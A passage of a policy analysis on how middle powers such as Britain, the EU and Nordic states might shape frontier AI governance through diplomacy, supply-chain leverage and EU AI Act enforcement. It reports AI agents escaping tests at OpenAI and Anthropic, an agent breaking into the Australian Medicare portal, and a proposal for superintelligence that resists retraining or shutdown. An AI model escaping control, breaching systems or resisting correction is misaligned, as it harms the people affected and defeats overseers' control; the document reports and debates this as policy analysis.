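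Five G20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) and the European Commission endorsed the Carolina Principles and then signed the September call within weeks. They had agreed to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, and then asked UN members to explore a new international institution. These positions could be compatible, because a body that writes standards and convenes meetings need not be a regulator. But the overlap also suggests that governments will sign quite different statements when neither is binding. The American principles are therefore not strong evidence that the G20 opposes oversight, nor is the Nordic call strong evidence that its signatories would pay for an institution.

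China's support probably had little to do with agreement on principle. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* interprets it as tactical, because both leading AI states gain when other countries put few limits on their models. That is plausible, though China has stricter rules at home than the principles recommend. European support was qualified. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said after the meeting that governments needed to coordinate closely against new threats, including the recent attacks by rogue AI models.

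On 4 December, The National reported that the G20 leaders would meet later that month. Trump, the host, planned to ask them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. Politico's sources expected no separate session on AI and thought the war in Ukraine would dominate the summit.

Formal adoption would make Britain's task harder. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that each presidency built on its predecessors' work on AI. In 2019, for example, Japan turned principles from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, into voluntary G20 principles. China is not an OECD member but accepted them in the G20, so a text written without China can later gain its support. Building on earlier work could now hinder the compact, because Britain would inherit a leaders' text that advises against new AI bodies.

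The principles are compatible with part of the British plan. They favour cooperation between governments and companies on vetting technology, so Britain could present common testing methods and incident reports as a way to put the principles into practice. A new inspectorate would openly contradict them. If Burnham wants American support, he has a strong reason to concentrate on standards and leave the inspectorate to others.

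He could also try to proceed without Washington. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other leaders adopted a declaration despite American objections. *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reports that South Africa refused to renegotiate it and that the White House accused the country of weaponising its presidency. At the same summit, Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI with effective human oversight and auditable systems. India could therefore be a useful partner for Britain, even though it stayed out of the September call. But the Johannesburg declaration dealt with subjects such as climate change, on which the other members could act themselves, and they have much less scope to do that with frontier models.

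### What the G7 and UN meetings revealed

France showed in 2026 that it could bring politicians and AI companies together. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, leaders of rich democracies discussed AI with the heads of major developers. Macron presented his November meeting, which several of the same companies attended, as a continuation. But of the seven G7 countries, only Canada and France had signed the Paris Call by the end of the day on 9 November.

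The UN Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, invited governments, companies, academics and civil society from around the world. It produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this cannot counter American and Chinese dominance but could strengthen other countries' collective position. Such a link would be useful now that Finland and Norway have one initiative, France another and Britain a third. Independent evaluation and incident reporting would be the obvious place to start, since they appear in all three.

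Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank, warn that competing global AI governance regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards, and that new international mechanisms could have little substance. Middle powers have trouble avoiding both problems. A small group of similar governments can agree on specific rules, but a rival group may then adopt different ones. Opening meetings to every government avoids rival groups, but the members may agree on little more than meeting again.

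Burnham has said that his G20 plan would bring together other countries' initiatives, including Norway's. In September, Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, proposed that Britain sign the Nordic call and then broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. He thought the two sides could agree on mandatory testing of frontier models if the rules protected competition between companies and countries.

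### Will Washington and Beijing settle it between themselves?

The United States and China may well reach a deal on AI between themselves, because two parties can agree more easily than 20. The two governments agreed in May to reopen their direct dialogue. Lutnick said their officials also talked during the September meeting in North Carolina, a few weeks before Xi Jinping was due to discuss AI with Trump in Washington. Trump is hostile to a "globalist scheme" but still talks to Xi, so he seems to object less to discussing limits with a rival than to letting other countries set them.

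Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the United States' lead on regulation, which would leave middle powers with little influence. The EU's market gives it more independence than Mallaby suggests, but it has no similar influence over Chinese laboratories or over models that American companies use only internally.

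However, talks between the two have been unsteady (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In the week of the North Carolina meeting, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called American models "distorted" and accused the United States of using safety to assert control over the technology. Lutnick said he saw no reason to relax restrictions on chip sales. The Chatham House researchers see a deeper obstacle in each government's fear that its rival will build a superior AI first and gain an advantage that nobody can match. Opponents of any slowdown use this fear to support their case.

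A third party's text might help the United States and China agree on limits. If Washington proposes a limit, Beijing may suspect a trap, and American critics may accuse their own government of giving up its lead. A proposal from Singapore or Switzerland does not raise the same suspicion, and both sides can accept it without appearing to give in to each other. But Britain describes itself as America's closest ally, so Chinese officials may distrust a British draft for the same reason they might distrust a British inspector.

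The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes The Guardian's Robert Booth, who compared Burnham and King Charles to Harold Macmillan as a go-between for John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Macmillan pressed Kennedy to keep negotiating, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But Britain was testing nuclear weapons itself, so it had something to give up and a natural place in the talks. It has no comparable stake in frontier AI, because an American company owns the main laboratory in London. The test ban therefore supports Krasodomski's point about needing both leading states.

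A draft agreement can be worth writing even if it will probably never be used. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States and China will both want an agreement within a few years, and that, if they do, a good draft would raise their chance of concluding one from 30% to 50%. The draft then adds four percentage points to the overall chance of an agreement (0.2 × 0.2). This is small, but a few dozen diplomats and engineers can produce a draft for far less than a government spends on a testing institute. The argument fails if the two countries would ignore the draft, or if middle powers write it instead of adopting national rules they could put in place immediately.

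A coalition's prospects also vary by subject. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries limit how capable their models become, so such limits will probably come from the two of them, if at all. Incident reporting is more promising for a coalition because the information takes little effort to provide, some American developers have already promised it, and the two leading states may have no reason to arrange it for others. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner if the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI accidents.

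## Could middle powers force limits on frontier AI?

Finland, France and Britain have asked developers and the leading AI states to accept limits. Middle powers could also withhold something developers need, such as chipmaking machines, memory chips or customers, until they agree. This threat works only if the loss would soon hurt the developer and be hard to replace, and if the country making the threat could bear its own losses.

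### What could they withhold?

An embargo on chips, or on the machines that make them, would slow AI developers without stopping them, because the chips they already own would keep running. Suppose developers have 100 units of computing power and expect to add 60 over the next year. If all new supply ended, they would have 100 units after a year instead of 160. They could still train new models, and would probably work harder to train them efficiently.

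In theory, the Netherlands has the strongest position. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence, TSMC makes most AI chips on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.) A ban on exporting new machines might take a year or more to affect AI developers, since TSMC could keep using the ones it has. Withholding spare parts and engineers would affect developers sooner. No other company could replace ASML quickly, though China is trying to build its own machines.

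A ban would be very costly for the Netherlands. ASML's sales were about €28 billion in 2024, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American components in ASML's best machines. A ban would also affect the United States more than China. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so a ban would mainly cut off the factories that supply American companies.

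Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chipmaking materials, including the light-sensitive coatings called photoresists. If Japan restricted exports, factories could run short within months because photoresists do not keep for long. But using this leverage even once can weaken it, because Japan risks losing customers permanently. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. Restricting materials could also put pressure on China, which produces more raw silicon than any other country but, according to Liu, relied on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69% of its supply.

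South Korea could probably affect developers fastest. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips, including Nvidia's, need. An export ban could reduce deliveries of AI chips within months. The American company Micron makes the same kind of memory, but would need years to build enough factories to replace both Korean suppliers. A ban would be risky for South Korea, however, because chips made up about a fifth of its exports in 2024 and it relies on American troops for its defence.

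Losing access to the EU would immediately cost developers revenue, and they could not easily replace a market of about 450 million mostly prosperous people. European companies would lose some of the best models, although they could turn to Mistral or Chinese models that anyone can download. A developer could still keep using its models internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

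Investment gives middle powers less leverage than it appears to. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth more than $2 trillion and owns shares in the largest American technology companies. If it sold those shares, other investors would own them and the companies would lose no cash. A hurried sale could also cost Norway a great deal.

The Gulf states have more influence because they can offer new investment, electricity and sites for data centres. Withdrawing that support could delay a project, perhaps until a neighbouring country or another investor took it over. But the United Arab Emirates has already traded its leverage for access to American AI. According to Chatham House, it gave up its hopes of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge data-centre programme involving OpenAI. Withdrawing would put that access at risk.

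In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". None of these countries has yet cut off supplies to force limits on frontier models.

### How EU law reaches foreign developers

In practice, middle powers apply economic pressure through regulation, and the EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control, according to Help Net Security's *EU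 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a company to correct a problem. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

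Middle powers can use access to their markets to get developers to accept reporting, testing and moderate precautions, but probably not a halt to development. For example, a developer that expected to earn €5 billion in profit from Europe over the next few years would probably pay €50 million for extra testing to protect that profit. But if the EU told it to abandon a model worth €100 billion worldwide, it would make more money by leaving Europe and keeping the model.

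European rules can still change what a company does outside Europe. After the EU adopted its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then found it cheaper to use them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI will follow this pattern, often called the "Brussels effect". Sceptics say a company can sell the same model worldwide and give only its European customers the full documentation, which costs little once the model exists. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be expensive.

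Both sides may be right about different duties. A developer can limit a training-data summary to Europe, but if it retrains a model to refuse requests for weapons advice, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere. Schwab and colleagues note that the code binds only the companies that sign it. Others must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

### What the EU has enforced

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. More than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries received questions about copyright and transparency. Some of the most advanced developers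 received another set about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release.

The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information, and the AI Office can test the model if the company's answers are insufficient. The office has hired 38 more staff to do this work, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

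The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were a harder case. Commission officials said in the summer that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. But on 6 November the Commission asked the companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that it had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report incidents is less useful if the developer has not noticed them.

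Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act contains exemptions for research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument succeeds, the EU could have some influence over models before their release. Otherwise, its power over developers will mostly begin when they sell something in Europe.

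Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The EU has therefore made foreign developers answer questions, but has not yet shown that it will fine a developer or remove a model from the market over safety.

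Three campaigning organisations have asked EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of penalties if necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example about computing use. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that the EU's implementation of the testing duty does not require a third party.

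Leicht doubts that the EU will enforce anything that seriously burdens a frontier developer, because the developer could ask the American government for help. The planned proceedings will test his prediction. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. But Congress does not control the administration's trade policy from day to day, and Leicht expects that even a Democratic president would not welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

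### What other middle powers have adopted

If other countries copied the EU's duties, a developer could no longer escape them by leaving Europe. Most have not. Schwab and colleagues mapped four kinds of rule in twenty jurisdictions: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

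The EU was the only jurisdiction with binding rules in all four areas. Japan and Kenya also covered all four, but entirely through guidance, strategies and proposals. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had nothing within the study's scope. Brazil had a few binding rules, but one of the main ones concerned the courts' own use of AI.

Most governments require little of developers, including on evaluation. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and thirty provided for an independent third party, with some offering both. Governments often named a kind of test without saying what result a model needed to pass.

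South Korea may be an exception. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as such a duty. South Korea also requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks but, unlike the EU, does not specifically mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

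Many of the testing bodies also lack power. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover a use of AI as a capability, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a model before they can act. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 included no way to detect violations.

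Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete than a different framework might. They also studied written rules, which can understate a government's influence. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Even so, no group of middle powers could yet close its combined market to an unsafe model, because in most of them the developer would not be breaking any legal duty.

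### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed a much more forceful coalition. It would try to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The coalition could start without American or Chinese support.

The proposal starts from the idea that AI will eventually automate AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper that the proposal builds on, argues that whoever has the best AI would then improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage would keep growing. The United States and China would race for a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. According to the paper, the race would end with one winner, with AI escaping human control, or with a war in which a country that is falling behind attacks the leader.

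Middle powers could try to side with the eventual winner of the race to superintelligence, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, their patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, they could not stop the patron from breaking its promises. Under these assumptions, preventing the race is in their own interest as well as everyone else's.

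Much of the argument depends on these premises. If progress slows before AI can automate research, the lead might not keep growing, and by the paper's own account its forecasts are less certain in that case. A country that expects slower progress has less reason to accept a trade war to prevent superintelligence.

The coalition's members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and limit imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research were unacceptable and how they would respond to each. As violations became more dangerous, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would recognise a right of self-defence against research that threatened them.

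Countries could escape these penalties by joining an inspection system. The proposal borrows this part from agreements such as MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would limit large training runs and dangerous research. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would lead the coalition, whereas Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers to press both countries into joining.

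The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, no member would have to pay for an embargo or provoke a superpower alone, which solves part of the free-rider problem.

Population is the harder condition to meet. The EU has roughly 18% of world GDP but less than 6% of the world's population. Adding Japan would raise the shares to above 20% of GDP but only about 7% of population. The EU and India together would narrowly meet both conditions, but India did not even sign the September call for control of frontier models. Without India or China, the coalition would need many large developing countries, which have less money to lose on trade but also more to gain from cheap AI.

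The condition also measures size instead of control over supplies. An agreement between the EU and India would include ASML but not TSMC, Japanese chemical companies or Korean memory makers. MIRI argues that a coalition could prevent superintelligence without every country's support if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. A rule based on shares of those supplies would better indicate whether the embargo could work.

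Even a well-chosen coalition could fail because of timing. According to the proposal, superpowers are likely to develop their own supply chains within a few years, and a government that thinks superintelligence is close might accept enormous temporary losses to get it. An embargo would therefore work best early, when the danger seems less certain and members are least willing to accept losses of their own.

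### Would members defect?

Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence the superpowers from outside, but says it gives members large rewards for defecting and no way to back out. An example with invented numbers shows when this would break the coalition.

Suppose several countries form a coalition to impose an embargo, and each loses 4 by taking part. If the superpower gives in, every country gains 10 from the lower risk of disaster, including any that left the coalition. The superpower offers one member a private deal worth 5, perhaps guaranteed orders for its factories and access to the best models. The figures below show what that member gets if the others stay.

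| | It stays | It takes the deal |
|---|---|---|
| The embargo works without it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| The embargo fails without it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

If the others can sustain the embargo without this country, it leaves, even without an offer, because leaving gives it 10 and staying gives it 6. If the embargo depends on it, as it might on the Netherlands or South Korea, it stays, because leaving would give it only 5. The coalition holds if it doesn't need the countries that leave and if every country it does need expects the embargo to succeed.

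But success is never certain. With an 80% chance of success, staying is worth only 4 (0.8 × 10 − 4), so even an essential member takes the deal, which is worth 5. It stays only if it thinks the chance is above 90%. If it expects another essential member to leave, it would lose 4 by staying. Each then has a reason to make its own deal before the others do, and the coalition collapses. The superpower has to persuade only one essential member, so it can offer that country much more than 5.

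Supporters of the proposal have suggested heavy penalties for leaving. At an 80% chance of success, a penalty of 2 would keep the essential member, because taking the deal would then be worth 3, compared with 4 for staying. A member that was not essential to the embargo would leave unless the penalty was more than 9. Punishing a former partner would also hurt the remaining members, who would already be in a trade war.

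Supporters also argue that governments will resist private deals once they understand how much they could lose. If success were worth 100 instead of 10, and its chance were still 80%, staying would be worth 76 to an essential member, far more than the deal. But a member the embargo could do without would still get 85 by leaving (80 + 5). Greater fear of superintelligence can keep a small group of essential suppliers together, but it does not stop other countries from free-riding.

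Leicht's objection is convincing for governments as they are now. Few have shown that they consider superintelligence dangerous enough to sacrifice major industries, and a single election could replace a leader who does. The objection would be weaker if the governments of a few suppliers shared the same fear and expected each other to hold firm.

### Helping the United States instead

An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends almost the opposite strategy, in which middle powers help the United States and demand lasting access to frontier models and new technology in return. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, but that the United States cannot be sure of beating China and needs allies for their chips, equipment and diplomatic support.

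The essay suggests several ways to make access harder to withdraw. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American companies, become such large customers that losing them would hurt those companies, and invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once they go public. Investing would also give middle powers a share of the profits. For example, a fund that owned 3% of a company would receive $3 billion if the company paid out $100 billion in a year.

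Access to AI could be worth more than shares in AI companies. Much of AI's value depends on combining it with factories, physical labour, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, businesses in other countries could keep a large part of the gains. They would keep much less if one company dominates or AI replaces most of that expertise.

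The plan still needs a threat in case Washington refuses. Middle powers would prepare to turn to China and, as a last resort, sell it the chips and equipment they now supply to the United States. By the essay's own account, this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable. The threat might also persuade Washington that its allies are unreliable and make it less willing to share its models.

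Forethought does not rule out asking for a slowdown, and suggests middle powers with more influence could demand one. But the basic bargain helps the United States move faster. A government that makes this bargain may be better protected from American domination but face a greater risk that AI escapes everyone's control.

### What American promises are worth

Conjecture and ControlAI assume that a country with superintelligence could ignore any promise it had made to weaker allies, so they want the United States and China to accept inspections before either gains that advantage. Their plan relies little on American goodwill but heavily on members keeping their promises to each other when Washington offers them a better deal.

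Forethought also doubts that an ordinary promise would last. It wants breaking a promise to have consequences, and its most extreme suggestion is to give allies a way to disable American data centres if Washington cuts off their access. It also proposes that developers build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would work only if the United States could not retrain the system, turn it off or replace it with a more obedient one. Forethought concedes that this could mean handing military and political power to AI permanently, and that other countries would find the arrangement very hard to check.

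In June 2026, the United States temporarily banned foreign use of Anthropic's models, which supports the doubts in both plans about unsecured promises. The ban is a particular problem for Forethought's approach because the Emirates had already negotiated privileged access, and the ban, as reported in the press, made no exception for them. A middle power that wants a better guarantee has to obtain it while the United States still needs that country's chips, customers or money.

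## What does a middle power risk?

The ordinary risks of safety diplomacy are less dramatic than those of a chip embargo, which no country has yet tried. A government may provoke Washington, disappoint other partners, spend money it needs at home, or endorse promises that make an unsafe industry look supervised. It may also help write rules that keep poorer countries behind.

### Retaliation

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives the US government a convenient way to punish foreign rules. The US Trade Representative can impose tariffs after finding that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. These tariffs have no maximum rate and no time limit, according to Mondaq's *New Tariffs To Replace IEEPA*. A safety test that delayed sales of American models would be an obvious target. But the stated grounds for the main tariffs of 2026 do not include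 AI safety, so the best evidence of this risk comes from disputes over other technology rules.

The clearest case is Canada, which was about to collect the first payments of a 3% tax on large digital companies when Donald Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025. Two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Its parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise about C$7 billion over five years, while Canadian exports to the United States were worth more than C$500 billion a year. Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August, citing the drug fentanyl.

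Despite American pressure, France has so far kept the 3% tax on digital services it introduced in 2019, and its lawmakers have proposed doubling the rate. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country with such a tax. A month later, the general American tariff on EU goods was 10%. Britain has also kept its digital tax. Britain's ban on social media for under-16s drew a warning from the American embassy, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

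| Date | Target | Complaint | American action | Status or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada | Digital services tax | Broke off trade talks | Canada dropped the tax |
| December 2025 | Former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners | Pressure on American platforms over online speech | Barred them from the country | In force when announced |
| June 2026 | Countries with digital services taxes | Unfair treatment of American companies | Threatened 100% tariffs | France and Britain still had their taxes in July |
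| July 2026 | 60 economies | Failure to ban imports made with forced labour | Imposed tariffs, mostly of 10% to 12.5% | In force |
| November 2026 | 14 economies | Excess manufacturing capacity | Proposed further tariffs | Hearings begin in January 2027 |

The July tariffs largely replaced a temporary global tariff that the administration introduced after the Supreme Court struck down its emergency tariffs in February. Mondaq's *Global Tariffs, Repackaged* (2026) lists an extra 10% for Britain, Canada and India, and 12.5% for Norway, Australia and Singapore, with many exemptions. These rates took effect two months before the September call for control of frontier models, so they cannot be a punishment for signing it.

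The November proposals came after the call, but the rates do not match its list of signatories either. According to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), Japan, which did not sign, would face the same 15% rate as the EU, whose Commission signed. India, which also did not sign, would face 25%. American officials also investigated Norway, which co-sponsored the call, but National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that they have made no finding against it so far.

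Singapore, another signatory, would face a 20% tariff, or 10% if negotiations satisfy Washington. The possibility of a lower rate lets American negotiators ask for concessions on almost anything, including AI rules, whatever the official reason for the tariff.

A government can reduce the risk of American retaliation by applying the same duties to American, Chinese and domestic developers, which makes a charge of discrimination harder to support. It can also begin with duties that some American companies have already accepted, such as incident reporting. Acting with other countries helps too, because a tariff on many suppliers raises more prices for American buyers. But the United States has just imposed tariffs on 60 economies at once, so acting together may not be enough to deter it.

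### Britain between Washington and the coalitions

Britain has resisted American pressure over taxes and social media, but it has been cautious about AI declarations. Like the United States, it declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, and it was absent from the September 2026 call. According to the Armenian news site Mitk, a person familiar with the government's thinking said Andy Burnham's team wanted international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House.

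On 22 September, the day after Finland and Norway launched the call, Burnham announced a military AI partnership with Washington. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reports that a British defence taskforce and the American military's AI office will work together to deploy compatible systems faster. ABC Color reports that in his UN speech that day, Burnham promised to seek global AI principles through the G20 and described Britain's AI Security Institute as working side by side with the United States. That same week, according to enikos.gr, Politico revealed that Washington had asked developers to keep new models from the institute.

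Britain may be losing credibility with the countries it hopes to lead. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, told Mitk's source of worries that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out if they could. Britain will soon ask other governments to support its Manchester Compact after declining to support theirs. They may reasonably wonder whether Washington has a veto over the British text.

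Staying close to Washington has also brought Britain disappointing rewards. The Tech Prosperity Deal, signed with the US during Trump's state visit in 2025, came with promises of £150 billion in investment in Britain. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle powerhouse* argues that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American backing, lacks the scale to resist pressure from the countries it depends on for AI.

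The other reading is that Britain gave up a few signatures to preserve something far more useful, its access to American models. Its testers need those models, and they can learn more from one early test than from another non-binding declaration. Washington allowed companies to resume sharing models in October. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had said in April that cooperation with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening the American relationship, Reuters reported. On this view, Britain can help its partners more by keeping its access to the models than by signing another declaration without it.

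The dates only partly support this defence. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain on 1 September, three weeks before the call, so closeness to Washington did not prevent the loss. Not signing the call may have made it easier to restore access, but nobody has shown that signing would have blocked it. The damage to Britain's credibility looks modest so far. Canada renewed its testing partnership with Britain in October, and Norway agreed to cooperate in November. More serious damage could appear in 2027, when Britain will need more from other governments than friendly meetings.

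Britain could limit the damage by publishing the conditions on which it will sign other countries' texts, and applying them whether or not Washington approves. It could also make its access harder to withdraw. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that Britain ensure its continued access serves the interests of both Washington and the developers, and prepare in case that access ends. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that British AI hardware companies such as Fractile and OLIX could provide some leverage.

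In the military partnership, by contrast, Britain relies on American technology. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch" over systems that Britain relies on. A month before the American deal, Burnham signed one with Ukraine that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data. This gives Britain another partner but does not replace American models or chips.

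### Should the effort go into defences at home?

Leicht objects more broadly that middle powers and AI safety advocates are working on the wrong problem. He argues that foreign regulation of American companies works best when officials settle it quietly, before politicians and voters notice. The EU's data protection rules benefited from this lack of attention. AI is now too prominent for that, and each new attempt meets opposition sooner.

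Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. In middle powers, advocates lose influence when they ask a government to use its scarce leverage for a global mission instead of its own interests. He wants the movement to put much more of its limited staff, money and credibility into national strategy and defences against misuse. He warns that criminals may attack rich, poorly prepared countries first.

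Part of this argument applies to campaign groups more than to governments. A group with ten policy specialists may have to choose between working on a treaty and working on a cyber defence plan, while a government can assign them to different ministries. Burnham's government, for example, is planning cybersecurity reviews and legislation alongside the Manchester Compact, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). But governments still face some of this trade-off, because senior ministers' attention and the number of officials who understand frontier models are both limited.

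Domestic defences and international limits can also reinforce each other. If a country faces 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year and stops 90% of them, 100 succeed. Stopping 95% would reduce that number to 50, and so would an agreement that halved the attempts. Doing both would reduce it to 25. If improving defences costs less than reaching an agreement, as it may for a country with many neglected systems, Leicht is right to start with defences.

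The calculation works for attacks that a country can survive and learn from. But an engineered disease could spread from a country with no protection to one with excellent hospitals, and even one release might do unacceptable harm. An AI system that escapes human control could likewise exploit poorly protected computers in any country. National vaccines, backups and monitoring would reduce the harm but could not stop either event from starting abroad. Leicht might answer that diplomacy cannot stop them either if the leading AI states refuse to cooperate. The case for diplomacy is therefore strongest for modest agreements, such as incident warnings, that also make domestic defences work better.

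The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) likewise argues for pursuing agreements and national strength together. He wants middle powers to reform existing institutions, agree on norms for new threats, build smaller coalitions and develop sovereign capabilities. Before funding a diplomatic project, a government can test whether it is balancing the two well by asking what the project would do for its own hospitals or power grid if no other country joined.

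### "Sovereign AI" as a rival use of money

Plans for national AI capacity compete for funding with testing and domestic defence. StateUp's *Why National AI Capability Is a Coordination Challenge* (2026) notes that Britain's sovereign AI initiative has £500 million, enough to fund the country's testing institute for seven or eight years at its current budget. Advocates of sovereign AI disagree about how such money should be spent.

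Chatham House says a country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with similar countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. For Britain, it recommends enough domestic computing to run essential AI services, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and a technology shared with other middle powers. This is one of the cheaper options because a country can run models without training them.

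In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht similarly advises these countries to buy enough computing for crucial services, stay out of the race to build models, and invest in industries that turn cheap AI into goods. Germany and Japan, for example, could automate their factories further and offer that capacity to Washington in return for access.

ECFR proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a club of middle powers would develop frontier AI together and share the cost, partly by betting on new methods such as AI for robotics. Members would own the result, so no foreign government could withdraw it. But if ten governments each contributed $2 billion a year, the total of $20 billion would be less than 3% of what the five largest American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. The plan therefore depends on finding a cheaper method, and success would add another frontier developer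 whose models need testing.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* focuses more on preserving middle powers' choice of partners. Its example is Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure AI supply chains from minerals to models. The EU joined in June 2026 after France initially objected. Brookings sees the group as useful but argues that middle powers fall back on US-led arrangements when they have built none of their own. A framework of their own would cost less than a frontier model, but it would give members less to use if they lost access to American systems.

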